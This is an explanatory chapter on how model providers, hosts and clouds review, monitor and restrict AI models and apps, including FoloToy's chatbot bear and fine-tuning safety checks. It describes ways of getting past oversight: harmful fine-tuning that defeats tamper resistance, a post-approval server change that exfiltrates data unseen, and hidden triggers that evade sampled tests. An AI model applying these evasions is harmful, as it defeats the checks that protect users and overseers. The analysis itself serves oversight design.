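Sites that host models have more practical power than publishers do, because removing a model makes it harder to find. In a study that first appeared in 2023, Gorwa and Veale examined how Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai, a site for image models, handled troublesome uploads. They identified four practices, which they judged useful but limited: licences, restrictions on access and use, automated moderation, and rule-making in public. Moderating models is harder than moderating photographs, because a model is an open-ended tool and its file doesn't reveal everything people will make with it.

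In 2022, a YouTuber trained a language model on posts from a notoriously offensive section of the forum 4chan and uploaded it to Hugging Face. The site restricted access and then disabled downloads, but neither step removed the copies people had already downloaded.

Since then, deepfakes have become the main test of whether a seller can control what owners change. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) found nearly 35,000 downloadable model variants made to imitate identifiable people, almost all of them women. Users had downloaded these variants, most of which were hosted on Civitai, almost 15 million times.

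In May 2025 Civitai, the site best known for AI models that imitate real people, banned them after pressure from its payment processors. These companies could cut off the site's income, much as Apple can cut off a developer's, though they do not review models themselves. In July the news site 404 Media reported that users had moved more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, so many remained available. Apple's removals are more effective because iPhone owners in most countries have no other app store.

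### Can weights resist harmful changes?

If nobody can lock the computer that runs a model, perhaps a publisher can build the protection into the weights. Researchers call this tamper resistance. They aim to keep the model useful for ordinary purposes but make it hard to fine-tune for harmful ones.

In early attempts, researchers trained a finished model to withstand harmful fine-tuning. Some of these defences looked strong in their inventors' tests, but Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, found that small changes to the tests could make the protection fail. An attacker can try many variations in private, so a defence must withstand far more attacks than its inventors thought of.

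A more promising approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025) filtered text about biological threats out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on such text and performed about as well as unfiltered models on unrelated tasks. But they could still use dangerous information that someone supplied in a prompt, for example through a search tool. Filtering is likely to be less useful against hacking, because attacking software takes much of the same knowledge as writing and repairing it.

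*TamperBench* (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, some with added defences, against nine kinds of tampering. Some defences worked better than others, but neither this work nor earlier studies have produced one comparable to code signing. Current methods can make harmful modification slower and more expensive, which may deter people with little skill or money. A well-funded group with its own data and computers is much harder to stop, and if someone finds a weakness, the publisher can't repair copies already released.

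Review before release matters more for open weights than for an iPhone app, because Apple can pull an app later. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned a version of the model to be as dangerous as it could make it in biology and hacking. It judged that even this version fell short of its threshold for high risk, and went ahead with the release.

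## What happened when model providers reviewed applications before launch?

OpenAI has tried something close to App Review. When it began offering access to its language model GPT-3 in June 2020, it required developers to get approval before launching anything built on the model. It dropped that requirement in March 2023 in favour of monitoring. In December 2025 it brought review back, but only for software that runs inside ChatGPT.

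### Applying to launch a GPT-3 app

A developer with an account could experiment freely, but needed approval before the app went live. Packt's *Going live*, part of a programming guide, explains that an app was live if it served the model's output to more than five people, even if they all worked for the developer. A developer who launched without approval could lose access immediately and without warning, and might never get it back.

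Applications needed review even if users never saw the model's text. On OpenAI's forum, a developer posting as s1 described a program that used GPT-3 to find musicians' names in comments, matched them against its own database and discarded the model's output. Someone who appeared to work for OpenAI replied that this still counted as going live.

According to OpenAI (2020), reviewers asked whether OpenAI supported the type of use, how open-ended the application was, how risky it was, how the developer would deal with misuse, and who would use the application.

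OpenAI treated open-endedness as a key factor in its reviews. If an app turns any prompt into pages of text, a spammer can use it as easily as a novelist can. An app that only answers questions about one company's products is much harder to misuse. Developers could make an open-ended app safer by filtering its output, limiting its topics or having a person check the text before anyone else saw it.

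Developers filled out a form for OpenAI with their LinkedIn profile, their company website, a description of the app in no more than five lines, and the amount of text a user could enter and receive. They also answered questions about intended users and safeguards. They had to submit a video of the app, up to two minutes for each feature, showing how it handled at least one irrelevant or inappropriate input. OpenAI usually replied within two business days with an approval, a request for more information or a refusal.

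Developers could guess their chances of approval before review, because OpenAI's guidelines rated common uses. Packt's *Exploring GPT-3* walks through an app that answered questions only from a file its developer had written. Under the guidelines, such an app appeared to be "Almost-always approvable", though OpenAI still decided case by case.

OpenAI's review of GPT-3 apps mainly checked their intended use. It checked the finished app less thoroughly than Apple does, because much of the evidence was the developer's own description and video. OpenAI also had no equivalent of code signing. An app's instructions to the model sat on the developer's servers, so the developer could rewrite them the day after approval. OpenAI could notice the change only by looking at the app's traffic.

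### What OpenAI learned from the first two years

OpenAI removed the waiting list for new accounts in November 2021, when tens of thousands of developers were already using its models, but it kept reviewing applications before launch. OpenAI (2021) also banned some kinds of content outright, including adult content, because its system couldn't reliably distinguish harmful uses from acceptable ones.

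In March 2022, OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* reported that the company had stopped hundreds of people or groups from misusing GPT-3. Many were misusing it in ways OpenAI had not expected or had thought would be rare. The company had prepared for political disinformation and, with its programming model Codex, for malware, but it also had to deal with spam for dubious medical products and users role-playing racist fantasies.

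OpenAI limited the length of the model's output as a precaution, because past influence campaigns had paid people to write long texts. When it tried longer outputs with a few customers, it found that the limits had little effect on how often people broke the rules. It came to think that short posts boosting misleading content might be the greater danger.

Reviewers can only ask about dangers they have thought of, and in 2020 nobody had much experience with how people would use a language model. Apple's reviewers can draw on more than a decade of bad apps. OpenAI had to learn from products already in use, which is an argument for monitoring. But the people it caught were the ones the review had failed to stop or deter, so those cases don't show that the review was useless. OpenAI did not publish how many applications it refused, or why.

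### Why did OpenAI stop?

OpenAI replaced the review with a largely automated system on 1 March 2023, the day it opened ChatGPT's underlying model to developers. In TechCrunch's *Addressing criticism, OpenAI will no longer use customer data*, a spokesperson explained the change by saying that OpenAI's monitoring had "significantly improved" over the previous year and that "the overwhelming majority of apps were approved". OpenAI would now monitor developers' traffic and investigate apps that looked suspicious, rather than make developers wait for a decision on an idea.

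The point about monitoring is fairly strong because traffic data shows how people use an app after launch and what the developer changes after review. OpenAI's experience with output limits suggests the form was a poor predictor of misuse.

The approval rate is weaker evidence. In a hypothetical case where OpenAI approved 95 percent of 10,000 applications, it would still have refused 500, and those refusals might have been pointless or might have prevented most of the serious harm. The rate also leaves out developers who read the guidelines and never applied. A very high approval rate could therefore mean either that the review deterred spammers from applying or that it approved everything it received.

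OpenAI also had commercial reasons to stop reviewing applications. Microsoft had just invested billions of dollars in the company, which reportedly expected only $200 million in revenue for 2023. Human reviewers would have slowed its growth, particularly with the ChatGPT model attracting new developers. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told TechCrunch that one of the company's biggest priorities was working out how to become "super friendly to developers".

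Both motives were probably real. If monitoring was just a cheaper way to get the same protection as pre-launch review, OpenAI could have shown this by running both at once for a few months and publishing how many harmful apps each caught. It published no such comparison, so outsiders have to judge monitoring by its later results.

### The FoloToy teddy bear

Kumma is a $99 teddy bear sold by FoloToy, a Singapore company. It talks with children using a language model, which in 2025 was OpenAI's GPT-4o by default. The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested Kumma and two other toys for children aged 3 to 12. In conversations lasting up to an hour, the bear explained sexual fetishes in detail and asked the user which would be the most fun to explore. It also gave instructions for lighting matches.

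Reports disagree about what happened next. The table gives the best-supported dates.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 November 2025 | PIRG publishes its findings |
| 14 November 2025 | OpenAI confirms that it has suspended FoloToy, which halts sales of all its toys |
| 24–25 November 2025 | FoloToy announces that sales are resuming after a week's safety review |
| March 2026 | PIRG reports that OpenAI says FoloToy's access is still revoked |
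| November 2026 | PIRG reports that Kumma performed better in new tests |

OpenAI's suspension of FoloToy more likely happened on Friday 14 November 2025 than in the following week. Landymore's *OpenAI Blocks Toymaker After Its AI Teddy Bear Is Caught* quotes OpenAI's email to PIRG and says the company confirmed the suspension that Friday. OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025), published on 20 November, dates the suspension to "earlier this week", which would mean the 17th or later. The one-day difference over the return to sale may be due to time zones, since Must Share News' *S'pore firm's AI teddy back on shelves after suspension* dates FoloToy's statement to the Tuesday in Singapore.

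Which model the bear used afterwards is less clear. FoloToy said on its website that Kumma now ran on a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, according to South China Morning Post's *Singapore firm’s AI teddy bear returns after raising eyebrows over sex fetishes* and The Star's *AI teddy back on the market* (2025). But Landymore, in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*, found two versions of OpenAI's newer GPT-5.1 among the options on FoloToy's customer website. Neither company answered when he asked whether OpenAI had lifted the suspension.

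That headline probably claims too much. The menu on FoloToy's website shows only what the company advertised, and OpenAI later told PIRG that it had not restored access. Landymore reports in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* that FoloToy was still advertising GPT-5.1 at that point. He suggests that FoloToy may have been lying, opened a new account under another name, or used one of OpenAI's open-weight models. GPT-5.1 is not an open-weight model, so the label would still have been wrong in that last case.

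FoloToy could also have accessed OpenAI's models through another company. Coze is a tool for building chatbots and can run on different models. Forbes reported in January 2024 that ByteDance was using OpenAI's models for Coze under a licence from Microsoft. If that was still true in late 2025, "Coze" and "GPT" could both have been accurate descriptions of what the bear ran on, but no public evidence settles whether they were.

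### What the bear shows about monitoring

OpenAI acted within about a day of PIRG's report, faster than most regulators could have. But in its statements, OpenAI didn't mention any earlier warning from its own monitoring. Outsiders found the problem by buying the toy and talking to it, much as journalists exposed Facebook's research app before Apple revoked Facebook's certificate.

Traffic may be a poor guide to this sort of harm. The same explanation of how to light a match is harmless for an adult but not for a three-year-old, so a monitor needs to know who the users are. OpenAI's reviewers used to ask about this. The traffic might still have indicated who the users were, because developers usually send standing instructions with each request. If FoloToy's instructions told the model to play a teddy bear talking to a child, OpenAI could have searched for accounts with similar instructions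 and tested their products.

The old review might not have caught the fault either. FoloToy would have had to say that its users were children, which might have led OpenAI to refuse the app or demand stronger filters. But a two-minute video would hardly have shown how the bear behaved after an hour. A reviewer would have needed a working toy and plenty of time to find that out.

OpenAI's suspension of FoloToy also cut off only one supplier, so FoloToy could keep selling the bear with another company's model. The bear offered a model from the French company Mistral, and in PIRG's tests of that model, the bear told researchers where to find knives, pills and matches.

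Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that by November 2026 Kumma had started cutting off inappropriate conversations, even long ones. Two of the seven toys that PIRG tested that year, a panda from GoLabs and a rabbit from Alilo, still gave sexually explicit answers, and their filters grew less reliable as conversations went on. PIRG had also criticised the rabbit in 2025, and Alilo had promised a "rigorous and detailed" review.

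The suspension may be why FoloToy did better than Alilo, but the bad publicity, the lost week of sales and the change of model could also explain it. A comparison of two toys can't show which of these caused the difference.

### Signing up with an email address and a credit card

A ban works only if the provider can recognise a banned developer who comes back. For its March 2026 report, PIRG tested what providers ask new customers for. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card. Only Anthropic asked what the testers wanted to build and whether it was for minors. PIRG then built a chatbot that imitated an AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, in less than 15 minutes each.

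These checks are much less strict than the ones Apple uses to catch banned developers who try to enrol again. OpenAI asks for ID before organisations can use some of its more advanced models, but PIRG evidently didn't have to provide ID to build its bear.

PIRG also found at least five toys whose sellers claimed to use Google's Gemini models, which Google forbids developers to use in products for minors. The sellers could have been lying about the model, but if their claims were true, a simple search of toy listings would have found breaches that Google had missed.

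OpenAI holds that the toymaker must keep children safe. It told PIRG that it enforces its policies against developers and runs classifiers, programs that sort text by type, to help detect harm to minors. R.J. Cross, who leads PIRG's work on AI toys, objects that this leaves child safety to third parties whom nobody has vetted. A provider could easily ask each new customer whether the product is for children. Developers could lie, but the provider would learn from honest answers which products to test, and could more easily justify banning a developer who lied.

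Campaigners have since turned to retailers. On 23 November 2026 more than 155 child safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling chatbot toys likely to appeal to children under 16 until independent tests show they are safe. The campaigners counted more than 50 such toys on Amazon's American site. Many of the listings recommended the toy for children as young as three but carried an age setting of 16 to 18. Retailers can block a toy whichever model it runs on, which no single model provider can do.

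### Review returns inside ChatGPT

OpenAI resumed pre-launch review on 17 December 2025, when it began accepting apps for a directory inside ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT* (2025) gives examples of what the apps can do, such as ordering groceries and searching for an apartment. OpenAI now calls these products plugins, the same name it gave an earlier set of add-ons that it withdrew in 2024. A developer who uses the API to build a separate product, as FoloToy did, still doesn't need approval to launch.

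One likely reason for the different treatment is that users find plugins in OpenAI's own directory, much as iPhone owners find apps in Apple's. Users may reasonably assume that OpenAI has checked the plugins.

Suppose the medicine reminder company wants ChatGPT to read and update a patient's list of reminders. It sets up a server with two tools, which are functions the model can call. One lists the reminders and the other adds a new one. The server follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside software. OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements* explains how to get such a plugin into the directory.

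The company first proves its identity. OpenAI rejects any plugin published under a name that it hasn't verified.

OpenAI then scans the server and copies each tool's name, description, inputs and outputs, along with labels for what the tool can do. One label shows whether a tool only reads data, and another shows whether it can do something irreversible, such as deleting a file. If the company submitting the app marks the tool that adds reminders as read-only, the label is false, and mismatches like this are a common reason for rejection.

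The company also submits a privacy policy and a set of test prompts with the answers the plugin should give. If users need to log in, the company provides a demo account that works without a code sent by text message. OpenAI may then use automated scans, human reviewers or both. It checks whether the tests produce the promised answers and whether the plugin returns personal data that the privacy policy doesn't disclose. If the plugin passes, the company can choose when to add it to the directory.

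After that, OpenAI periodically fetches the tool descriptions and compares them with the published ones. If the company has deleted a tool, OpenAI removes it from the plugin immediately. A new tool stays hidden until it passes automated checks. If the company has changed a tool, users keep the old description until the new one passes.

A developer can appeal a rejection or removal by replying to OpenAI's email with reasons and any new information. OpenAI reserves the right to remove a plugin for any reason without notice, much as Apple does with apps.

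### Code that stays on the developer's server

Plugin review is more thorough than the GPT-3 form because it checks the developer's identity and tests the product. But OpenAI's documentation acknowledges that changes to the developer's server take effect before a scan can find or approve them. OpenAI keeps a copy of each tool's description, but not of the program that runs the tool.

The medicine company could therefore pass review and later change its server so that the tool for listing reminders also sends each patient's prescriptions to an advertiser. The tool's name, description and labels would stay the same, so comparing them with the published versions would not reveal the change. ChatGPT would still receive a correct list of reminders.

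OpenAI has some protection because the tool's answers pass through ChatGPT, where it could see if a tool suddenly started returning advertisements or malicious instructions. Developers also can't move an approved plugin to a different web address without submitting a new plugin for review. But OpenAI can't see what the server does with the data it receives.

Apple has a milder version of this problem with apps that rely on their developers' servers. With an MCP plugin, most of the program may run on such a server. Requiring a new review for every server change would solve the problem only if OpenAI also ran the code itself, and it would delay urgent fixes. A more practical precaution is to send a plugin as little personal information as possible. OpenAI already requires developers to request only the data their apps need.

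### Developers who waited a month

Some developers say the process is slow and opaque. In *App rejected after a month with no explanation*, a post on OpenAI's forum, the developer _millie.on reports waiting about a month before the app's status changed to "Rejected". The developer found no reason on the dashboard and had received no email. The first reply was advice to appeal by answering the rejection email. Support staff then said they couldn't see the reviewers' notes and suggested fixing the app and resubmitting it.

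In the same discussion, the software company Mergado reported that its submission had been in the queue for just over a month. By the time it published a first version, it had updated its server several times. Its users had old tool descriptions that no longer matched the server, and the plugin malfunctioned. OpenAI tells developers to keep their servers compatible with the published descriptions while an update awaits review, so Mergado could perhaps have avoided the fault, though a quicker review would also have reduced the damage.

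These individual accounts don't establish how often OpenAI fails to explain a rejection, especially since people with smooth approvals rarely post about them. OpenAI promises in its documentation to tell developers which checks a plugin failed, so _millie.on's experience looks like a breakdown of the process. OpenAI gives no estimate of review times and asks developers not to request faster treatment, whereas its reviewers in the GPT-3 years usually answered within two business days.

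### Cloud companies as a second gatekeeper

Many businesses use models through a cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft, which adds its own conditions to the model provider's. On Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models, new users of Anthropic's models must submit a form describing their business, their intended users and how they plan to use the models. Amazon grants access once it receives the form, so the process records intended uses more than it reviews them.

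Microsoft goes further with the OpenAI models it sells on Azure. For the first few years, businesses had to apply and explain their plans before they could use the models. Microsoft has since opened the service more widely, but it filters prompts and responses by default, and customers need permission to turn the filters down. Permission depends on who the customer is and how they will use the models. A hospital or a police force might have a good reason to process descriptions of violence that the filters would block.

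A second reviewer can catch what the first one misses, and a cloud company may know a business better than the model provider does because it already sells that business storage and computing. But a developer banned by the model provider can also get around the ban by signing up through a cloud company, unless someone notices that it is the same developer. Amazon doesn't share Bedrock customers' prompts with the companies that make the models, so Anthropic can't monitor that traffic as it monitors its own.

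*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) discusses proposals to make cloud companies check their customers' identities, as banks must. Most concern training, where a few large customers rent huge amounts of computing power for long periods. Checking the people who use a model is harder because they send enormous numbers of small requests, many generated by software. Inspecting each request also intrudes more on privacy than recording who rented a data centre.

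Ansari rates 20 ways of monitoring or controlling models in use and finds that providers already operate the basic technology for 15 of them. Ansari assumes, however, that the business cooperates and the user has low or moderate skill, and a toymaker that had opened a new account to escape a ban would not be cooperating.

### Access for vetted organisations

Some providers choose which customers get access to a model's most dangerous abilities. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it judged the model too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for a general release. Instead, it offered the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their own software first. The launch partners included Apple, Google and Microsoft, and Anthropic also gave access to about 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software.

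OpenAI started a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. Security professionals can verify their identity to use OpenAI's models for work that safeguards might otherwise block, and companies can apply for their teams. In April OpenAI offered vetted defenders GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that refuses fewer security requests.

Vetting makes sense in this field because a provider often can't tell the purpose of a request from its text. A bank's security team and a criminal might both ask a model to find a flaw in the same program and prove that it is exploitable. Knowing that the request comes from the bank gives the provider a reason to allow it. The provider can also investigate a few dozen organisations in far more depth than everyone who could pay for access.

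Even at a vetted organisation, an employee could misuse the model or an intruder could steal an employee's login, so the provider still needs to monitor what approved customers do. Selection also leaves out people who may need the protection. Volunteers maintain much of the software that large companies depend on, and a volunteer is less likely than a bank to have a security department that can apply for access.

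## Can a fine-tuned model be reviewed the way an app is?

Vetting helps a provider know who is using its model, but fine-tuning lets a customer change the model itself. If the training happens on the provider's servers, the provider can inspect the data first and test the result before anyone uses it, in a process broadly similar to App Review. But an app reviewer can rely on the phone to limit what an app does, while a model has no such limits inside it. A few hundred tests can easily miss a fault that users will run into.

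### From training data to deployment

Suppose the medicine reminder company wants its assistant to answer in the short, plain sentences its nurses use. It collects 500 patient questions with good answers and uploads them to Microsoft's fine-tuning service on Azure.

Almost any business can start fine-tuning a model on Azure. According to Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, the company needs an Azure subscription and staff accounts with the right permissions. An ordinary user can train a model, but only someone with an owner's role can deploy it. Because the company assigns these roles itself, they offer some protection against a careless employee but none against a dishonest company.

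The company then chooses a base model, and the provider controls this step more tightly. In May 2026 Microsoft's list consisted mainly of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, their smaller versions and some open-weight models. GPT-5 was only in private preview, although OpenAI was already selling GPT-5.5. Other providers have also withheld their best models from fine-tuning. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025) recorded that Anthropic offered only Claude 3 Haiku, an older and smaller model, for fine-tuning through Amazon's Bedrock service. AWS's *Claude 3 Haiku* gives that model's end date as 10 September 2026 in most regions and November in the rest. Providers may set these limits as much because of cost as out of caution, but as a result few outsiders can fine-tune a frontier model.

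Next the company uploads its examples in a single file, with one conversation per line. Microsoft checks the format and requires at least 10 examples, though it recommends starting with 50 good ones. It then screens the text for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. Customers cannot change the thresholds for this screening, according to Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*. Even a hospital with permission to relax Azure's ordinary content filters would have its examples screened at the standard thresholds.

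Fine-tuning takes minutes or hours. Microsoft uses a method called low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of extra numbers and leaves the original weights unchanged. For example, a model might contain a 4,096 by 4,096 grid of weights, or almost 16.8 million numbers. The method could represent the change to that grid with two smaller grids of 4,096 by 8. Together they hold 65,536 numbers, about 0.4 percent as many.

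When training ends, Microsoft simulates conversations with the new model and measures how often it gives harmful answers. If the rate is too high in any category, the customer can't deploy the model. If a customer pauses training early, Microsoft evaluates the partly trained model before providing a working copy. Microsoft doesn't charge for training if the data or the model fails its safety check.

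### What each provider checks

Google also still offers fine-tuning, for its Gemini models, but it documents the process differently. The table compares the two companies' published descriptions.

| Stage | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Screens the examples for four kinds of harmful content | No safety screen described in its tuning overview |
| After training | Tests the model in simulated conversations and can block it | Optional test of quality, such as fluency; no safety test described in the overview |
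| In use | Filters prompts and answers by default | Runs classifiers, may have staff read suspicious prompts, and can suspend the customer |

Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* describes an optional quality test, and the customer decides what it measures. Google may well run other checks that it doesn't describe there. The Future of Life Institute credited both Google and Anthropic with having "safety mitigations" for fine-tuning but did not list them.

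Google gives much more detail about monitoring. For most Gemini models, if its classifiers detect possible abuse, Google Cloud may store the customer's prompts for up to 90 days and ask the customer to explain them. A customer who doesn't fix the problem can lose access. However, customers with a separate master agreement are exempt from this logging by default. Such agreements are usually for large organisations, so Google may be monitoring some of its biggest customers least closely.

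Amazon has a similar process for customised versions of its own Nova models. According to AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection*, automated tools look for violations, and Amazon may then ask how the customer is using the service. It can suspend a customer who doesn't answer or won't comply.

OpenAI, which is closing its fine-tuning service, has published a longer list of tests than Microsoft has. Its *Supervised fine-tuning* lists 13 categories, including propaganda, threats and instructions for illegal acts. Each category has a pass mark, which OpenAI does not disclose.

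A model could pass Microsoft's tests for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm and still give patients wrong information. If the medicine company's training examples contained an out-of-date dose, for instance, the model might repeat it to every patient. Hacker and Holweg's *The regulation of fine-tuning* therefore proposes dividing the work. The original provider would test the base model for general risks, and the company that adapts it would test the result in the setting where people will use it. The medicine company knows the right doses, so it is better placed than Microsoft to catch this mistake, but it also has less reason to look hard for faults that would delay its launch.

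### Permissions for apps, prompts for models

The iPhone's sandbox prevents an app from reading another app's files, so a reviewer can rule that out without predicting everything the app will do.

Nothing confines a fine-tuned model's answers in this way. The model turns a prompt into an answer by doing arithmetic with billions of numbers, and a reviewer can't read those numbers to predict its response to a question about an overdose. The answer depends on the wording of the question and the earlier conversation, and it may differ even when a user repeats the same question, because models usually generate text partly at random.

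Researchers at HAI, Stanford's institute for AI research, found that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when the training examples contain nothing explicitly harmful. Screening the data is therefore not enough, and the provider also has to test the finished model.

The company can also limit what the model has access to. If the assistant can only display text, no amount of fine-tuning will let it delete a patient's records. If the company connects it to a records system, it can make that access read-only. Like the iPhone's sandbox, these limits hold whatever the model does. They don't prevent harm from the text itself, such as the wrong dose.

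In some ways a host is better placed than Apple. It can ask the base model and the tuned one the same questions to see what the training changed. It can monitor requests after launch. If it finds a serious fault, it can withdraw the model from every user at once, because the only working copy is on its servers.

### How many tests would be enough?

Suppose the tuned model gives a harmful answer to 1 in 10,000 prompts, a failure rate of p = 0.0001. The provider tests it with prompts drawn at random from the kind that patients send.

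The chance that a single test turns up nothing is 1 − p, or 0.9999. If the tests are independent, the chance that n of them all turn up nothing is (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

For a 95 percent chance of seeing a failure, (1 − p)^n has to equal 0.05. Taking logarithms of both sides gives:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) = −2.9957 / −0.000100005 ≈ 29,956

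The provider needs about 30,000 tests to be fairly sure of seeing the fault even once. Smaller numbers do much worse.

| Random tests | Chance of seeing at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63.2% |
| 30,000 | 95.0% |

To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault at least once, a reviewer needs about 3/p tests, where p is the failure rate, because ln(0.05) is close to −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. For a fault that appears once in a million prompts, that is about three million tests.

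A model that passes every test can still give harmful answers. If 30,000 tests turn up no failures, the provider can be reasonably confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. But at a rate just below that, a product that handles a million prompts a day would still give almost 100 harmful answers daily.

A company that serves models can easily run 30,000 prompts, but judging the answers is harder. A person who read one answer a minute would need 500 hours, so the provider will probably use another model as the judge. If that model caught every harmful answer but also wrongly flagged 1 harmless answer in 1,000, it would flag about 3 harmful answers and 30 harmless ones among the 30,000. If the provider rejected every model that got a flag, it would reject nearly all of them, including the safe ones. The provider therefore needs people to read the flagged answers, or a pass mark that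 allows some flags.

Targeted testing can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. If all the failures occur on prompts about self-harm, which make up 1 in 200 of the prompts patients send, and the model fails on 1 in 50 of those, the overall failure rate is still 1 in 10,000. Testing only self-harm prompts raises p to 0.02, so the same formula gives 149 tests instead of 30,000.

Microsoft's and OpenAI's categories are targets of this kind. They work if the provider has correctly guessed which harms the model will produce. If the model instead fails on questions about mixing two particular medicines, 149 prompts about self-harm won't reveal it. OpenAI's GPT-3 reviewers had the same difficulty when they prepared for political disinformation but encountered spam promoting dubious medical products.

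The calculation also assumes that users' requests resemble the random sample, and some won't. A person who wants a harmful answer can keep rewording the request and share whatever works. Random testing would also almost certainly miss a fault that appears only after a rare cue, such as a particular phrase, which would work like the hidden trigger in a bait-and-switch app.

This strengthens the case for monitoring after launch. An assistant that answers 10,000 prompts a day will answer 30,000 in three days, so the fault will probably appear in that time. Someone still has to notice it, as with the FoloToy bear, and by then a patient will have received the harmful answer.

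### Developers who failed without knowing why

Safety tests also block models that appear harmless. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a developer described tuning GPT-4.1 mini to turn questions about data into a list of steps for analysing it. The model failed OpenAI's safety test. The developer then retrained with the same settings on an older dataset that had passed before, and that model failed too. The developer asked whether something had changed at OpenAI.

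Apparently it had. A reply said OpenAI had rolled out an update to stop the problem happening again, and suggested waiting a day or two before retrying a rejected job. The thread doesn't establish what went wrong, but if an unchanged dataset passes one month and fails another, the test is more likely at fault than the data. Other OpenAI customers have reported jobs that stopped because the safety test itself hit an internal error, which a developer can't fix by editing examples.

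Chance can also produce false rejections. Suppose a harmless model has a 1 percent chance of failing each of OpenAI's 13 categories by bad luck. If the categories are independent, the formula from the sampling problem gives it a 1 − 0.99^13, or about 12 percent, chance of failing at least one. The 1 percent is invented, but a provider that adds categories will block more harmless models unless it loosens each pass mark or retests the failures.

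Developers whose models fail get only a limited explanation. OpenAI promises to name the categories a model failed, but some of its definitions are circular. It defines "sensitive" as sensitive data that violates its policies, and "advice" as advice that violates its policies. A developer whose training examples are about spreadsheets could read both and still not know what to change. Microsoft's messages are no more specific.

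An example of a failed answer would be far more useful. A dishonest developer could use such examples to train a model that passes the test and misbehaves elsewhere, so the provider has a reason to hold some back. But it could show one or two without revealing the whole test.

Microsoft would have trouble doing even this later, because it stores only the final verdict, deployable or not deployable. This protects the customer's private data but leaves little to examine if the customer appeals a month after the verdict.

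Some developers need a different standard rather than a better explanation. A company training a model to recognise threats, for example, needs examples of threats. Amazon lets approved businesses adjust the moderation of two of its Nova models in four areas but keeps fixed controls that protect children and privacy, according to AWS's *Amazon Nova now supports the customization of content moderation settings* (2025). Those settings apply to models in use, but a similar approval for training data would help a health company that trains on conversations with depressed patients.

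### OpenAI closes its service

OpenAI began closing its self-serve fine-tuning in May 2026 and will take no new training jobs after 6 January 2027. Its stated reason is that customers need fine-tuning less. *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes an email to developers in which OpenAI wrote that newer models such as GPT-5.5 were "much better at following instructions and formats" and that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster". The medicine company, for example, might get its short, plain sentences by asking for them in each prompt.

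The explanation is plausible, but it doesn't fit every customer. Google still recommends fine-tuning for complex or unusual tasks where prompting isn't enough, and Google Cloud now offers a form of it that rewards a model for good reasoning. Sawers also quotes Laurie Voss of Arize, which sells AI monitoring tools. Voss says a few companies with their own specialists are training models more than ever, while most have moved to improving the prompts and tools around a model.

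In the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, one developer suggested another motive, that OpenAI was short of computing power. That is speculation, and so is saying that OpenAI acted for safety. Its email, as Sawers quotes it, doesn't mention misuse. An eight-month wind-down would also be an odd response to an urgent danger, since customers who already know how to fine-tune can continue until the end.

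Models that customers have already fine-tuned will stop working when their base models are shut down. OpenAI will shut down two versions of GPT-4o, along with GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, on 14 January 2027, so a customer who fine-tunes GPT-4.1 on the last permitted day will have about a week to use the tuned model.

OpenAI announced these shutdowns on 14 October, giving three months' notice. Its usual minimum for generally available models is six months, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. OpenAI doesn't explain the shorter notice, and the exception alone isn't evidence that it had such a concern. Some customers may be able to keep a model running longer by buying dedicated capacity from OpenAI.

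Customers can't take a tuned model with them to another company. They keep their training examples and can use them to tune a replacement there, but they have to pay for training and testing again. One developer in the forum thread asked whether the money spent on a tuned GPT-4.1 mini would be wasted. An iPhone developer whose app Apple removes still has the program, though they may have few other places to sell it.

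### When a modifier becomes a provider

The EU's AI Act distinguishes providers, which develop an AI model or system and put it on the market, from deployers, which use one professionally. Providers have much heavier duties. A deployer can become a provider by modifying the model or system it bought, sometimes without realising it.

Hacker and Holweg identify six ways this can happen. The Act distinguishes a model from a system, the product built around the model, and some duties apply only to one or the other.

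| What the company does | What it becomes |
|---|---|
| Builds a product around someone else's model | Provider of the system, but not of the model |
| Puts its own name on a high-risk system | Provider of that high-risk system |
| Puts its own name on a general-purpose model | Provider of the model, if courts extend the previous rule as Hacker and Holweg argue they should |
| Uses an ordinary system for a high-risk purpose, such as screening job applicants | Provider of a high-risk system |
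| Substantially modifies a high-risk system | Provider of that high-risk system |
| Fine-tunes a general-purpose model | Possibly provider of the modified model |

The last of these matters most for fine-tuning, and the Act is least clear about it. Its main text doesn't mention modifying general-purpose models. Recital 109, an explanatory passage, says only that a provider's obligations should be limited to the modification. For instance, the medicine company might add a description of its 500 examples to the original provider's technical documentation.

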